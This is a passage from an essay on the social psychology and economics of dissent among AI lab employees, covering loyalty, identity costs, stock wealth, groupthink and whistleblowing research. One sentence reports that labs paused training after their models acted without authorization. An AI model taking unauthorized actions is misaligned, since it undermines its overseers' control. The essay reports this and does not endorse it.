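But criticism might also make the lab more careful. If it lowers the risk from the lab's own system from 10% to 8%, the overall risk falls to 14.6%, even though the lab is now less likely to come first. If the lab stays the same but criticism leads to a law that lowers the rival's risk from 20% to 18%, the overall risk falls to 14.4%. If the lab was never safer than its rival, losing its lead doesn't raise the overall risk. The case for silence therefore holds only if the lab is much safer than its rival and criticism makes neither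 of them safer.

### Rules for every lab

The most obvious weakness in the case for silence is that a law could apply to every lab. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories agreed that competition prevents any lab from slowing down alone. People who defend staying at the front hold much the same view of the race, but the signatories concluded from it that they should publicly ask for rules that bind everyone.

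Employees who signed the petition were not necessarily criticizing their own employer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. An employee who accepts the argument could sign to ask for common rules and still keep quiet about a skipped test that would embarrass her lab. But lawmakers may need accounts of particular failures, including embarrassing ones, to work out what to require. A general warning that AI could be dangerous doesn't give them that information.

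A lab that asks for rules may also oppose specific ones. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. If an employee keeps quiet to protect her lab's influence, and the lab uses that influence to lobby against rules that would bind its rivals, her silence may be making the race harder to control.

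Defenders of the argument can reply that good laws may come too late. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the US can't pause because China won't, and a Massachusetts law can't bind a developer in Beijing. This reply is strong when the main rival is beyond the reach of any likely law, but much weaker when the rival is another American company, which is often what staff have in mind when they describe the race.

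### An argument anyone can use

Bessent's remark also shows that a government can use the argument about another country as readily as a lab can use it about a competitor. Employees of several labs could all believe that theirs is the most careful, and most of them would be wrong. Loyalty makes this mistake easy because people see their colleagues' good intentions up close and know their competitors mainly through news reports and gossip.

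The argument also sets no minimum standard. The lab only has to be more careful than its rivals, so if they become more reckless, it can lower its own standards too. A lab that skipped half of its safety tests would still be better than one that skipped them all. Someone confident that a competitor would do worse could defend almost any decision this way.

Defenders can fairly answer that an argument may be true even if people abuse it. Countries often falsely claim self-defense, but some really are defending themselves. Similarly, one lab may really be more careful than the others, and it can offer evidence by publishing its test results or stopping work when something goes wrong. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorization. Pausing sets a lab back in a race, so this is some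 evidence that the labs accept limits. But both were also said to be working on more powerful models, which makes it hard to tell how strict the limits are.

An employee can check her own reasoning by deciding in advance what her lab would have to do for her to stop defending it, such as releasing a model that had failed a test the lab had promised to respect. If she can't think of anything, she would defend the lab however it behaved, so its carefulness is not really her reason for defending it.

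Silence also makes it harder to know whether the lab is careful. Much of the evidence is visible only to insiders. If they keep quiet whenever it is unflattering, outsiders will think better of the lab than they should, and so will colleagues on other teams who rely on the same argument. People could then keep believing that the lab is safer than its rivals long after this had stopped being true.

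The best reply is probably that insiders can share such evidence privately with the board, an outside auditor or a regulator, who could correct the lab without giving its competitors an advantage. Employees who accept the argument can still say some things in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, wrote publicly that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for doing this with superintelligence. Confidential reporting is a reasonable alternative to public criticism as long as the recipients are able and willing to act. If they aren't, an employee who still says nothing in public is relying on the lab to correct itself.

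## When do strongly attached members speak up instead?

Strongly attached members are most likely to speak up when they think a practice harms the group itself and expect to have some influence over it. Nearly all the evidence concerns criticism made to fellow members. The few studies of criticism made in front of outsiders suggest that strongly attached members are more reluctant to speak up in that setting. They may also be slow to see a problem, which would help explain why some studies find them more outspoken than their colleagues and others find them quieter.

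### Dissent as a form of loyalty

People who identify with a group usually follow its norms. In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008), the psychologist Dominic Packer proposed the normative conflict model to explain why the same attachment sometimes leads them to challenge those norms.

In Packer's model, a norm is usually something that most members do. Normative conflict arises when a member compares the norm with another standard, such as her own moral values, a professional code or the way a rival group behaves, and decides that the group falls short. A member who identifies weakly with the group then mostly considers what would suit her, while one who identifies strongly considers what would be best for the group and is likely to try to change the norm if she thinks it is harmful. Strong identifiers who see no conflict go along with the group.

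Suppose a software company often releases products before its testers have finished. One engineer argues at every planning meeting that releases should wait. Another stops caring, ignores the schedule and looks for a new job. Neither conforms, but only the first is trying to change how the company works. Packer calls the first engineer's response dissent and the second's disengagement.

Strong identifiers don't always dissent when they see a conflict. Packer and Miners (2014), in *Tough Love*, treat the decision as a choice between competing goals. Their scheme, as Bükün (2021) describes it in *The Role of Emotions and Group Identification in Decision to Dissent*, includes "uneasy conformity", in which a strong identifier thinks a norm is harmful but follows it because she would lose too much by objecting. A strong identifier who stays silent may therefore see no problem, or may see one and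 put up with it. Weak identifiers sometimes dissent too, for personal reasons, if they would lose a lot by leaving the group.

### Harm to the group

Packer's *Avoiding Groupthink* (2009) examined whether people would publicly express worries about a problem in their group. Members who identified strongly with the group and privately thought the problem harmful expressed more concern in public, whether or not they expected others to agree. Members who identified weakly tended to stay silent.

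In *Loyal Deviance*, Packer and Chasteen (2010) asked what kind of harm prompts dissent. When people recalled disagreements in their groups, strong identifiers said they had spoken for the group's sake. In two experiments, people thought about how a norm could harm either their group or individuals. Strong identifiers were willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group, but not after thinking about harm to individuals. A final study found similar results for opinions that people posted in what they believed was a real chat room.

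*The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent* (Packer, 2010) reports figures for an enlarged version of one of these experiments. The 145 participants, all students at the University of Toronto, read either that 84% of their fellow students had fairly positive attitudes toward plagiarism or that 84% favored limits on free speech on campus. Some then wrote arguments about how this opinion could harm the group, and others about how it could harm individuals in the group. Afterward, they all rated their willingness to dissent on a 6-point scale. Among those who wrote about harm to the group, willingness was 0.31 points higher for each extra point of identification with the university. Among those who wrote about harm to individuals, it was 0.15 points lower, which could be due to chance.

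This limits what the model predicts about wrongdoing. A company that overcharges elderly customers harms them but may profit from it. A strong identifier would have reason to dissent if she thought the practice would damage the company or betrayed what it stood for. Concern for the customers might not be enough, though these experiments did not test harm to outsiders. Staff at a mission-driven lab may more easily see harm to the public as harm to the lab, since endangering the public also goes against the lab's stated purpose.

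Packer found that students who were both open to new ideas and conscientious were more willing to dissent, whichever kind of harm they had written about and however strongly they identified with the university. Whether a lab's staff speak up may therefore depend partly on whom it hires and partly on how attached they become.

Studies of other groups have found similar results, although nobody in them risked losing a job by dissenting. *Loyal rebels?* (Dahling and Gutworth, 2017) describes a study of a university's recreational soccer league, in which players who identified strongly with their team were more likely to dissent when it set an unambitious goal. In another study, strongly identified Republicans were more willing to defend the Affordable Care Act, a health law their party opposed, to other Republicans if they felt both normative conflict and anxiety about the party's future.

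### Breaking rules at work

Dahling and Gutworth applied the model to workplaces by studying "constructive deviance", which means breaking an organization's rules to help it or the people it serves. For example, a restaurant employee might accept an expired gift certificate to keep a regular customer. The researchers surveyed 102 working students and then 539 full-time US employees, who reported their rule-breaking a month after answering questions about identification and normative conflict.

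In both samples, people who identified more strongly with the organization broke more rules only if they felt considerable conflict with its rules. The effect was small among the full-time employees. For those one standard deviation above average in conflict, each extra point of identification on a 7-point scale was associated with about 0.14 points more rule-breaking on a 5-point scale. For those one standard deviation below average, identification was practically unrelated to rule-breaking. Unease about how the organization did things accounted for this pattern, which suggests that strong identifiers break rules partly to relieve their own discomfort.

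However, an employee who quietly bends a rule has not told anyone that the rule is wrong. Some constructive deviance may resemble the unethical behavior that other researchers have linked to identification, since both involve breaking rules for the organization's benefit. The conflict scale also mostly covers inefficient or counterproductive rules. Dahling and Gutworth dropped two statements about the norms that matter most for principled dissent, those that are dangerous or encourage unethical behavior, because the statements fitted the rest of the scale least well.

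Bükün used a version of the same scale with 306 employees of Middle East Technical University in Turkey and found the opposite pattern. Each extra point of identification was associated with 0.26 points more willingness to oppose harmful practices when employees felt little conflict, but only 0.07 points more when they felt a lot. Strong identifiers said they would oppose such practices at either level of conflict.

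The wording of the questions may explain part of this result. They described practices as harmful, so an employee who saw nothing wrong at the university could still say she would oppose such practices. The scale also counted avoiding anything that would bring the university bad press as nonconformity, and employees' agreement with that statement averaged 6.15 out of 7. Agreement was lowest, at 4.80, for openly expressing their views on the university's mistakes, for instance by emailing its mailing lists. Someone eager to protect the university's image could therefore score high on this scale without criticizing it in front of outsiders.

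### Having a say

Employees who identify strongly with their organization may speak up only if they think it will do some good. In *Exploring Nonlinearity in Employee Voice*, Tangirala and Ramanujam (2008) studied 586 nurses and their "voice", the expression of challenging but constructive concerns, opinions or ideas about work. The study concerned patient safety at a large Midwestern hospital, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Communication Behavior and Upward Communication*.

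Nurses spoke up most when they felt they had either very little or a great deal of control over their work. The researchers thought people with little control speak up because they are dissatisfied, while people with a lot of control do so because they expect results. Nurses who identified strongly with their organization spoke up less than weak identifiers when they felt they had little control, but more when they felt they had a lot.

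A devoted researcher who helps decide when to release a model could therefore speak up often, while an equally devoted recruiter with no say in the decision rarely does. Control also tends to increase with rank, so senior people who identify strongly with the organization may be more willing to speak up once they see a problem.

Fair procedures may also help. In Tangirala's dissertation, *Individual, group, and leader influences on employee communication in high-reliability contexts*, hospital employees who identified with their workgroup were less likely to stay silent, and this effect was stronger where they thought procedures were fair. An employee who cares about her team may still keep a concern to herself if she expects an unfair hearing.

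Members who identify strongly with a group may also have to choose between keeping it stable now and improving it later. Packer, Fujita and Chasteen, in *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* (2014), ran two experiments that encouraged people to think either abstractly or concretely. Strong identifiers were more willing to dissent when they thought abstractly, a way of thinking that favors long-term goals. A lab employee might find it easier to object when thinking about what the lab should be in ten years than when thinking about Friday's deadline.

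*Voices of Loyal Members* (Jung and Choi, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on behavior because peers rated how much each person spoke up. Jung and Choi surveyed 455 cadets at a South Korean military school, using Mael and Ashforth's identification scale. About two weeks later, a randomly assigned peer rated each cadet's voice. Cadets who scored one standard deviation higher on identification were rated 0.28 standard deviations higher on voice, controlling for how well the school and its officers treated them.

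Speaking up was also associated with better performance ratings from supervisors, but only among strong identifiers. Jung and Choi suggest that supervisors may see them as acting for the organization, and that loyal members may wait until a problem is serious before raising it. If they do wait, their objections may be easier to believe but come too late to stop a decision. However, the cadets' school officially encouraged suggestions, and peers rated behavior such as offering ideas for new procedures, so few cadets would have been accusing their commanders of wrongdoing.

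These studies and Packer's experiments support four conditions that make strong identifiers more likely to speak up within a group:

- They believe a practice harms the group as a whole.
- They have enough control over their work to expect that speaking will matter.
- They think the organization's procedures are fair.
- They are thinking about the group's long-term good.

The first condition has the most evidence. The evidence on fairness comes from one hospital study of workgroups, so it may not apply to attachment to a whole company.

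### Seeing a problem and speaking about it

Packer argues that people dissent only when they hold a view that differs from the group's and have a motive to express it. In their experiments, he and Chasteen largely supplied the differing view by having participants think about how a norm could do harm. At work, employees have to notice the harm themselves, and those who identify strongly with their organization may be less likely to do so.

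The surveys are consistent with this. Strong identifiers reported less normative conflict in both of Dahling and Gutworth's samples (the correlation was −0.40 among students and −0.57 among full-time employees) and in Bükün's survey (−0.24). Causation could run the other way, since people who think an organization's rules are bad may stop identifying with it. Packer also believes that identification can make members more alert to problems that harm the group. Strong identifiers could be more alert to such problems and still report less conflict if they watch closely for threats to the group but give its familiar practices the benefit of the doubt.

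Leaders can also affect whether employees see a conflict. *The double-edged sword effect of ethical leadership on constructive deviance* (2022) proposes that ethical leaders reduce normative conflict both by improving an organization's rules and by convincing employees that the rules are legitimate. Employees have good reason to object less when the rules improve, but a persuasive leader could also keep them quiet about bad rules.

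In Dahling and Gutworth's larger survey, strong identifiers broke rules slightly less often overall than other employees (a correlation of −0.10). But among people who felt the same amount of conflict, strong identifiers broke rules slightly more often. They were readier to act on a conflict, but felt so much less of it that they broke fewer rules overall.

The same reasoning applies to speaking up. The chance that an employee speaks is the chance that she judges a practice wrong, multiplied by the chance that she speaks if she does. Suppose a lab shortens its safety tests to meet a deadline, with these invented figures for its staff:

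| | Weak identifiers | Strong identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the decision wrong | 60% | 30% |
| Of those, object internally | 20% | 40% |
| **All who object internally** | **12%** | **12%** |
| Of those who judge it wrong, object externally | 10% | 5% |
| **All who object externally** | **6%** | **1.5%** |

If everyone in a survey were told that the decision was wrong, 40% of strong identifiers would be willing to object internally, against 20% of other members. But managers would actually receive complaints from both groups at the same rate, because strong identifiers are half as likely to judge the decision wrong in the first place. Strong identifiers who do judge it wrong are half as likely as other members who do so to speak externally, which makes strong identifiers a quarter as likely to speak externally overall.

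If 45% of strong identifiers judged the decision wrong instead, 18% would object internally, more than among weak identifiers. In general, if attachment halves the chance that members see a problem, it has to double the chance that those who see it speak up to keep the number of objections the same. Rank seems to work in a similar way. Among Kennedy's senior federal employees, seeing less wrongdoing outweighed a greater readiness to report it.

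### Would they go public?

A person who dissents for the group's good has to consider whether publicity would harm the group more than the practice they object to. This problem does not arise in most tests of the model because the audience belongs to the group. Packer's Toronto students said whether they would give a speech or write to a student newspaper, whose readers are mostly students, and the Republicans were disagreeing with other Republicans.

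Packer's *On not airing our dirty laundry* (2014) found that members who identify strongly with their group hold back criticism when they are thinking about how it relates to other groups. Employees of AI labs may be in that situation nearly all the time, because the labs compete closely for customers, staff and the lead in research. A researcher who criticizes her lab freely in a meeting might defend it against the same criticism from a rival's employee.

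Members who criticize the group to outsiders also annoy other members. In three experiments reported in *Keeping it in-house* (2005), Hornsey and colleagues found that people reacted worse to these members than to those who criticized the group internally. People thought that members who criticized the group to outsiders had chosen a less appropriate audience and done more damage, and rated their personalities less favorably. Elder, Sutton and Douglas found a similar reaction in *Keeping it to Ourselves* (2005). *Redefining Loyalty* (2026), a study of political dissenters, notes that groups are especially likely to reject dissenters when the dissenters seem selfish or the group feels insecure about its standing. A lab that has fallen behind its competitors could be particularly hard on an employee who criticizes it in public, even if she means to help.

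But concern for reputation is sometimes a reason to speak. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2019) studied how people respond to wrongdoing by a member of their own political party. People were reluctant to report it publicly while it was still private, presumably to protect the party's reputation. The researchers conclude that concern for reputation and a feeling of responsibility for the group determine whether people protect a wrongdoer or denounce him. Once a scandal is public, silence may look like approval, so it does less to protect the group. If AI researchers behave similarly, those who identify strongly with their lab would be more likely to join public criticism of it than to start it.

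Feeling responsible for the party made people more protective when the wrongdoing was private, whether they felt at one with the party or the researchers had assigned them a position of responsibility in it. Those who felt most at one with it were willing to consider tampering with evidence. Participants were deciding whether to report an individual, so their responses may not predict how employees would respond to a company policy. But the result suggests that senior staff may be especially reluctant to disclose a failure that outsiders don't yet know about.

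A member who identifies strongly with the organization might still go public if her internal objections failed and she thought only outside pressure could fix it. In Packer's terms, that would be dissent. But after months of losing the argument, she might instead have stopped identifying with the organization, and her public criticism would then be part of leaving it.

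## Does wealth weaken these ties or strengthen them?

Wealth probably makes employees freer to criticize their employer if they have moved it into cash or other investments. It does much less for people whose fortune is still in the employer's shares, because criticism could cost them part of it. Owning shares may also make people more attached to the employer, although the evidence for this is weak. No one seems to have measured wealth, identification and dissent in the same people, so this answer relies partly on economic theory.

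### The cost of going against one's group

Economists usually explain behavior by what people gain or lose in money, goods and effort. Akerlof and Kranton's *Economics and Identity* (2000) adds self-image. It proposes that people place themselves and others in social categories, each with rules about how its members should behave, and feel anxious when they break their own category's rules. That anxiety lowers their utility, the economist's measure of how well off people are by their own standards. Losing money also lowers utility, so a person can weigh one loss against the other.

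In their simplest model, two people think of themselves as "Greens", and Greens are supposed to choose Activity One. One of them would prefer Activity Two. She would gain V from choosing it but lose I in self-image. Her choice would also threaten the other Green's self-image. He can restore it by punishing her, which leaves him somewhat worse off and makes her lose L.

Akerlof and Kranton applied the model to matters such as women in traditionally male jobs, not to whistleblowers, but it also suits an employee who wants to criticize her company in public. V is then the moral value she places on speaking, I is her identity cost and L is the harm she expects from other people's retaliation. If they are ready to retaliate, there are three possible outcomes:

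- If V is less than I, she stays silent, and would do so even if nobody retaliated.
- If V is more than I but less than I + L, she stays silent because she expects retaliation.
- If V is more than I + L, she speaks and accepts the consequences.

A law that stops retaliation could change the behavior of employees who stay silent because they fear it, but it may do little for those who identify so strongly with the company that they would feel like traitors if they spoke up. In the model, people retaliate only when the threat to their self-image outweighs what they would lose by retaliating, so devoted colleagues are more likely to retaliate against a critic than indifferent ones.

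In *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, Akerlof and Kranton (2005) distinguish employees who are "insiders", who identify with the firm and lose utility when they act against its interests, from "outsiders", who lose utility when they work hard for it. A firm can motivate insiders with smaller differences in pay, so it may profit from turning outsiders into insiders. Their main example is the US military academy at West Point, which cuts new cadets' hair, puts them in uniform and spends four years teaching them to think of themselves as officers.

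In this model, attachment substitutes for money. Akerlof and Kranton note that the two can also be complements, because a firm may find it worthwhile to pay insiders more to get even greater effort from them. A lab that gives its staff both a strong sense of mission and many shares would fit that description.

### A rule for speaking up

These ideas suggest a simple rule. A person speaks if

moral value of speaking > utility of the money lost + identity cost.

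The moral value must exceed the right-hand side. Akerlof and Kranton measure the utility of income by its natural logarithm, which rises more slowly as income grows. If the same is true of wealth, the utility a person loses by speaking is the logarithm of her wealth beforehand minus the logarithm of her wealth afterward. This loss depends on the proportion of her wealth that she loses, not the number of dollars.

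The invented figures below show how the threshold could change as an employee gets richer.

| Wealth and expected loss | Cost of lost money | Identity cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has $1 million, loses $0.5 million | 0.693 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Has $40 million, loses $0.5 million | 0.013 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| Has $40 million, loses $0.5 million, more attached | 0.013 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Has $40 million, loses $20 million | 0.693 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
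| Has $40 million, loses $20 million, more attached | 0.693 | 0.8 | 1.49 |

Suppose she puts the moral value of speaking at 0.6. If she risks only half a million dollars by speaking, she stays silent with a fortune of $1 million but speaks with $40 million. If owning shares has made her more attached to the company, raising her identity cost to 0.8, she stays silent even with $40 million. She also stays silent if speaking would cost her half of the $40 million, because losing half of any fortune lowers utility by 0.693. If her identity cost has risen and half her fortune is at stake, she is less likely to speak than before she became rich.

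Few critics could halve a company's share price. An employee is more likely to lose half her wealth by being fired while most of it is in unvested shares. With the higher identity cost, a loss of about $7 million, less than half her wealth, would be enough to return the threshold to 0.99, its level when she had $1 million.

Wealth also changes what makes up the threshold for dissent. Identity accounts for 30% of it for the employee with $1 million and 96% for the one with $40 million who risks only $500,000.

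Rewards for whistleblowers should have less effect on the rich for the same reason. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays eligible whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects, according to a law-firm blog post (Posner, 2016). Suppose each employee would lose $0.5 million by reporting but receive $5 million from the SEC. The employee who started with $1 million would gain 1.70 in utility, more than twice the higher identity cost, while the employee who started with $40 million would gain only 0.11, less than the lower identity cost.

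The rule assumes that a person adds the two losses together. Akerlof and Kranton cite experiments in which payment weakened other motives, such as fairness, so money and identity might interact. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) provides the best evidence that they don't interact much. In its laboratory experiment, financial rewards made people considerably more likely to report wrongdoing that helped a firm at the public's expense, and did little to weaken the influence of expected social approval or disapproval. But the experiment tested rewards rather than financial losses, and its participants had no long history with the firm.

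The logarithm is also only one way to measure utility. If the value of extra money falls faster than the logarithm implies, a rich person can lose half her fortune with little regret. For example, if utility were minus one divided by wealth, losing half of $40 million would reduce her utility by a fortieth as much as losing half of $1 million. But people tend to feel losses more keenly than equal gains (loss aversion), so the threat of losing unvested shares may affect them more than the table suggests. Unvested shares also give people a reason not to quit, but those who stay can still speak up.

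### Do shares make people more attached?

The table assumes that owning shares could raise an employee's identity cost from 0.3 to 0.8. Researchers have not measured identity costs in this way, but they have studied whether employees who own shares feel closer to their company.

The largest study, *Employee Ownership and Promotive Voice* (Cooper, Fang and Wan, 2025), analyzed a survey of about 16,500 employees at seven US companies, some of which had an employee stock ownership plan. In such a plan, the company grants shares to staff and a trust holds them, usually until retirement. The study measured psychological ownership, the feeling that a company is "mine", by asking employees to rate how much they felt like an owner from 1 to 10. Psychological ownership is not the same as identification, although the paper treats identification as part of it.

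Among employees with a lot of influence over their work and the company, plan members scored about 0.7 points higher on feeling like owners than similar employees who weren't members. Among those with little influence, membership made no significant difference. If the same is true of identification, owning shares would most strengthen the attachment of senior staff, who also tend to own the most.

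Employees who felt like owners in turn made more suggestions for improvement, but the difference was tiny. Those who thought staff shared in the company's success made suggestions slightly less often, once the researchers controlled for other differences. Cooper and colleagues suspect that people may quietly put up with some problems if they expect a share of the profits. This weakly suggests that a financial stake discourages people from speaking up. But the survey covered ideas for making the company more effective, not reports of wrongdoing, and it measured everything at the same time.

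Two older studies also connect ownership with identification. *Employee Ownership, Work Attitudes, and Power Relationships* examined a prosperous firm whose management had converted it to employee ownership, and found that the link between owning shares and identifying with the firm depended on employees' authority and status. *The Effects of Employee Ownership on Organizational Identification, Employee Job Attitudes* examined a trucking company that most of its employees had recently bought. Its results were consistent with many of the links the researchers expected, but employees who join together to buy their company are not typical shareholders.

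Other employees regard their shares only as an investment. David McConville, John Arnold and Allison Smith concluded that share ownership had "very little to do with ownership in the minds of employees", according to E-reward's *Employee share ownership and work attitudes*. Their manuscript, *Psychological Ownership and Employee Share Ownership*, relies on employees' own descriptions of their experience. Such descriptions can show what people believe about themselves, but may miss gradual changes in loyalty that they haven't noticed.

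Attachment may also lead people to own shares. Paterson and Welbourne (2020), in *I am therefore I own*, studied a company that had just gone public. Employees who identified more strongly with the company were more likely to buy its stock, both at the initial offering and in the following quarter. This held after the researchers controlled for several economic and psychological reasons for buying. If a survey finds strong identification among shareholders, that identification could therefore be a reason they bought or kept shares rather than a result of owning them.

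Ownership probably increases attachment a little for people who have a say in how the company is run. None of these studies suggests an effect large enough to nearly triple the identity cost, as the table assumes. But the studies mostly cover modest holdings, often in retirement accounts, and an employee who becomes a multimillionaire through her employer may react differently.

### How a shared stake can spread denial

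An employee who follows the rule knows that something is wrong and decides whether to say so. Her stake in the company could also affect whether she recognizes the problem. The economist Roland Bénabou showed how in *Groupthink* (2013), which presents a mathematical model of why groups ignore bad news that all their members have received.

In the model, everyone works on a joint project and sees the same early signal of whether it will succeed. People care about the final result, but they also enjoy hope and suffer from dread while they wait. After bad news, each person can either accept it and stop, or explain it away and continue. Denial brings comfort now but leads to worse decisions.

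Bénabou found that denial spreads when it harms other people, which he calls "Mutually Assured Delusion". If an overoptimistic colleague makes a realist better off, for example by working harder on a product that is still worth selling, the truth becomes easier for the realist to face. If the colleague's optimism does damage, the truth becomes harder to face, and the realist is more likely to deny it too.

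In an example with invented numbers, the project will gain 10 if the early news is good and lose 10 if it is bad, provided everyone pushes ahead. The early news is good 90% of the time. Each person loses 1 in effort by pushing ahead and nothing by stopping. Hope and dread count half as much as the final result.

Suppose the news is bad and half of each person's result depends on what colleagues do. If colleagues accept the news, they stop, and someone who also accepts it and stops gets 0. Someone in denial gains 5 from hope but loses 1 through effort and 5 through her own mistake, for a total of −1, so she would have been better off accepting the news.

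If colleagues push ahead instead, a realist loses 5 because of them and another 2.5 from dreading it beforehand, for a total of −7.5. Someone in denial loses the full 10 and another 1 through effort, but gains 4 from hope. She gains 4 rather than 5 because a person who habitually ignores bad news knows that she might be doing so now. Her total is −7, so everyone else's denial has made denial slightly more comfortable than realism.

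| Share of result that depends on colleagues | If colleagues face the news | If colleagues deny the news | What the group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Realist 0, denier −5 | Realist −1.5, denier −7 | Everyone faces the news |
| 50% | Realist 0, denier −1 | Realist −7.5, denier −7 | Everyone faces it or everyone denies it |
| 75% | Realist 0, denier 1.5 | Realist −11.25, denier −7 | Everyone denies the news |

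As people's results depend more on one another, facing the news becomes less attractive, because a realist suffers more from her colleagues' mistakes and helps herself less by stopping. Only people's stake in the group changes between the first and last rows of the example; their characters stay the same.

Large holdings of company shares create this kind of dependence. Bénabou expects collective denial where people have few ways out, such as when they can't sell their investments, and where a project usually pays off but occasionally ends in disaster. An AI lab whose staff own very valuable shares in it could meet both conditions. Selling the shares would reduce the dependence, but not remove it if staff believe a mistake by the lab could harm everyone, including former shareholders. Bénabou also mentions social identity as a source of dependence, so strong identification could encourage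 denial even in someone who owns no shares.

Denial also tends to spread downward. Workers can lose their jobs because of executives' mistakes, but they rarely do executives much harm with their own. They therefore have more reason to adopt their superiors' view of bad news than their superiors have to adopt theirs. If a lab's founders refuse to see a problem, their staff may sincerely fail to see it too.

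Bénabou's evidence comes mainly from corporate disasters. Employees of the energy company Enron had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock. They could have moved the money at almost any time before the company collapsed, but most never did. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until the last day. People who knew their company was failing would presumably have sold. The employees who kept their stock may have been in denial, but they may also have believed what executives told them or never gotten around to selling.

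A comparison with outsiders is more convincing. Bénabou cites research by Cheng and colleagues on midlevel managers who worked in mortgage securitization (turning home loans into tradable investments) before the 2008 financial crisis. These managers were more likely than real estate lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries to buy a house at the peak of the bubble, and slower to sell as prices fell. They probably believed in the market, since they risked their own money on it. But no one tested whether managers who had invested more were slower to raise concerns.

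The model also helps explain why organizations punish critics they would earlier have wanted to protect. Once people have taken comfort in denial, a colleague who brings up the bad news again makes them feel worse, and they may refuse to listen or try to silence her. Bénabou calls this "the curse of Cassandra", after the prophet nobody believed. But when denial is harmful, members would be better off agreeing in advance to protect dissenters, because people have less reason to ignore bad news if they expect to hear it again.

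### Stock options and whistleblowing

In the best-known study of equity and silence, Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal examined 784 shareholder lawsuits, filed between 1996 and 2011, that accused 663 US companies of misreporting their finances (Columbia Business School, 2016). They asked whether the companies had given ordinary employees more stock options. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, which makes options worth more, so employees who hold them can profit from the deception.

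Posner reports that before the misreporting began, the accused companies granted their rank-and-file employees options equal to 2.17% of the company's shares. This rose to 2.49% during the misreporting, compared with 1.62% at companies that were not accused, and fell to 1.67% after the misreporting came to light.

Among the accused companies, those with no known employee whistleblower granted options equal to 2.44% of their shares during the misreporting, while those with one granted 1.37%. Employees already held options equal to 6.14% of shares at companies with no known whistleblower and 3.47% at companies with one. Rajgopal's explanation was that companies were paying employees not to speak up.

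The figures fit that explanation but don't establish it. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal described their evidence as "circumstantial" because they could not observe employees' motives. In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan (2016) agreed and found the results puzzling in several respects. One puzzle is why an employee would keep quiet to protect her options when her silence protects them only if everyone else who knows also stays silent.

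Companies that grant many options may also differ from others in ways that discourage whistleblowing. They may attract people who already believe in the company, or grow so fast that few employees understand the accounts. The sample also includes only companies that shareholders sued, so the study would have missed any company where options kept everyone quiet and the fraud never came to light.

Options may be connected to the misconduct itself as well as to silence about it. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies that gave ordinary employees more option pay also did more to manage their reported earnings, through business decisions rather than accounting adjustments. The link was weaker where monitoring was more intense. An employee who has helped to meet an earnings target in this way may stay silent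 to protect herself, whatever her options are worth.

### Experiments with stock and options

Experiments avoid some of these problems. In the working paper *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 people who had received options to read about a manager who discovers accounting fraud. Options make up about 80% of the manager's yearly pay. They varied whether the first options would vest the next day or in four years, and whether the options were currently worth anything.

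On average, participants rated their likelihood of using an anonymous hotline at 5.69 out of 7. A comparison group of 216 salaried employees averaged 5.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This seems to be evidence against the idea that stock options keep employees silent, but 57% of the comparison group had also held options at some point. Participants also had little to fear from using an anonymous hotline.

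Participants were most willing to report when the options were valuable and about to vest (6.04), the opposite of what we would expect if people kept quiet to protect their money. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with something to lose may want to stop the damage quickly, but they also found a more self-interested explanation. Someone who sells their stock first can report the fraud without losing money when the share price falls, and 65% of the participants whose options were about to vest said they would sell on discovering the fraud. Most of those the researchers asked knew that this would be insider trading, which is illegal.

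Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) also found, in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, that being able to sell stock affected whether managers reported wrongdoing. When a large reward for whistleblowing was available, managers with restricted stock, which they could not freely sell, were more likely to report than managers with unrestricted stock. Without a large reward, restricted stock could discourage reporting. This roughly fits the rule, since a reward can make up for the loss on shares that a person can't sell. For someone with tens of millions of dollars in shares, the reward would probably have to be enormous.

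### Telling money from attachment

Both money and attachment could explain why option holders stay silent. An employee may keep quiet because she wants to protect her options, because receiving them made her feel like part of the company, or because she was already attached to it and so accepted options instead of a higher salary. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal measured options and whistleblowing but not attachment, while Paterson and Welbourne measured identity and stock purchases but not dissent. Cooper and his co-authors came closest to studying wealth, attachment and dissent together, but they asked about suggestions rather than dissent and recorded whether employees belonged to a share plan, not how wealthy they were.

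Comparing employees who sold their shares with those who kept them would not be enough to separate the two explanations. Selling removes the financial reason for silence, so sellers should speak up more if money was what kept them quiet. But if attached employees are more likely both to buy shares and to keep them, sellers would be less attached to begin with and might speak up more for that reason alone. It would be more informative to follow the same people before and after the company first allowed everyone to sell, provided researchers had measured their identification beforehand. Staff at AI labs whose shares have become very valuable would be obvious candidates.

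## How have AI lab employees dissented in public, and what may have kept others silent?

Since 2023, AI lab employees who criticized their own employers in public have mostly done so by signing a letter with many colleagues or by resigning and explaining why. A few have spoken alone and kept their jobs. Two of the signers' employers supported the largest joint statement, a petition in July 2026, so it is weak evidence that staff will defy their own lab. Most employees have said nothing in public. Attachment to the lab may explain some of their silence, but so could contracts, fear for their careers, having influence inside the company, or agreement with it. No one seems to have measured how much each matters.

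### Loyalty and money at OpenAI, 2023–2024

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and resigned. He returned within days. Investors had been preparing to buy shares from staff at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that sale in doubt.

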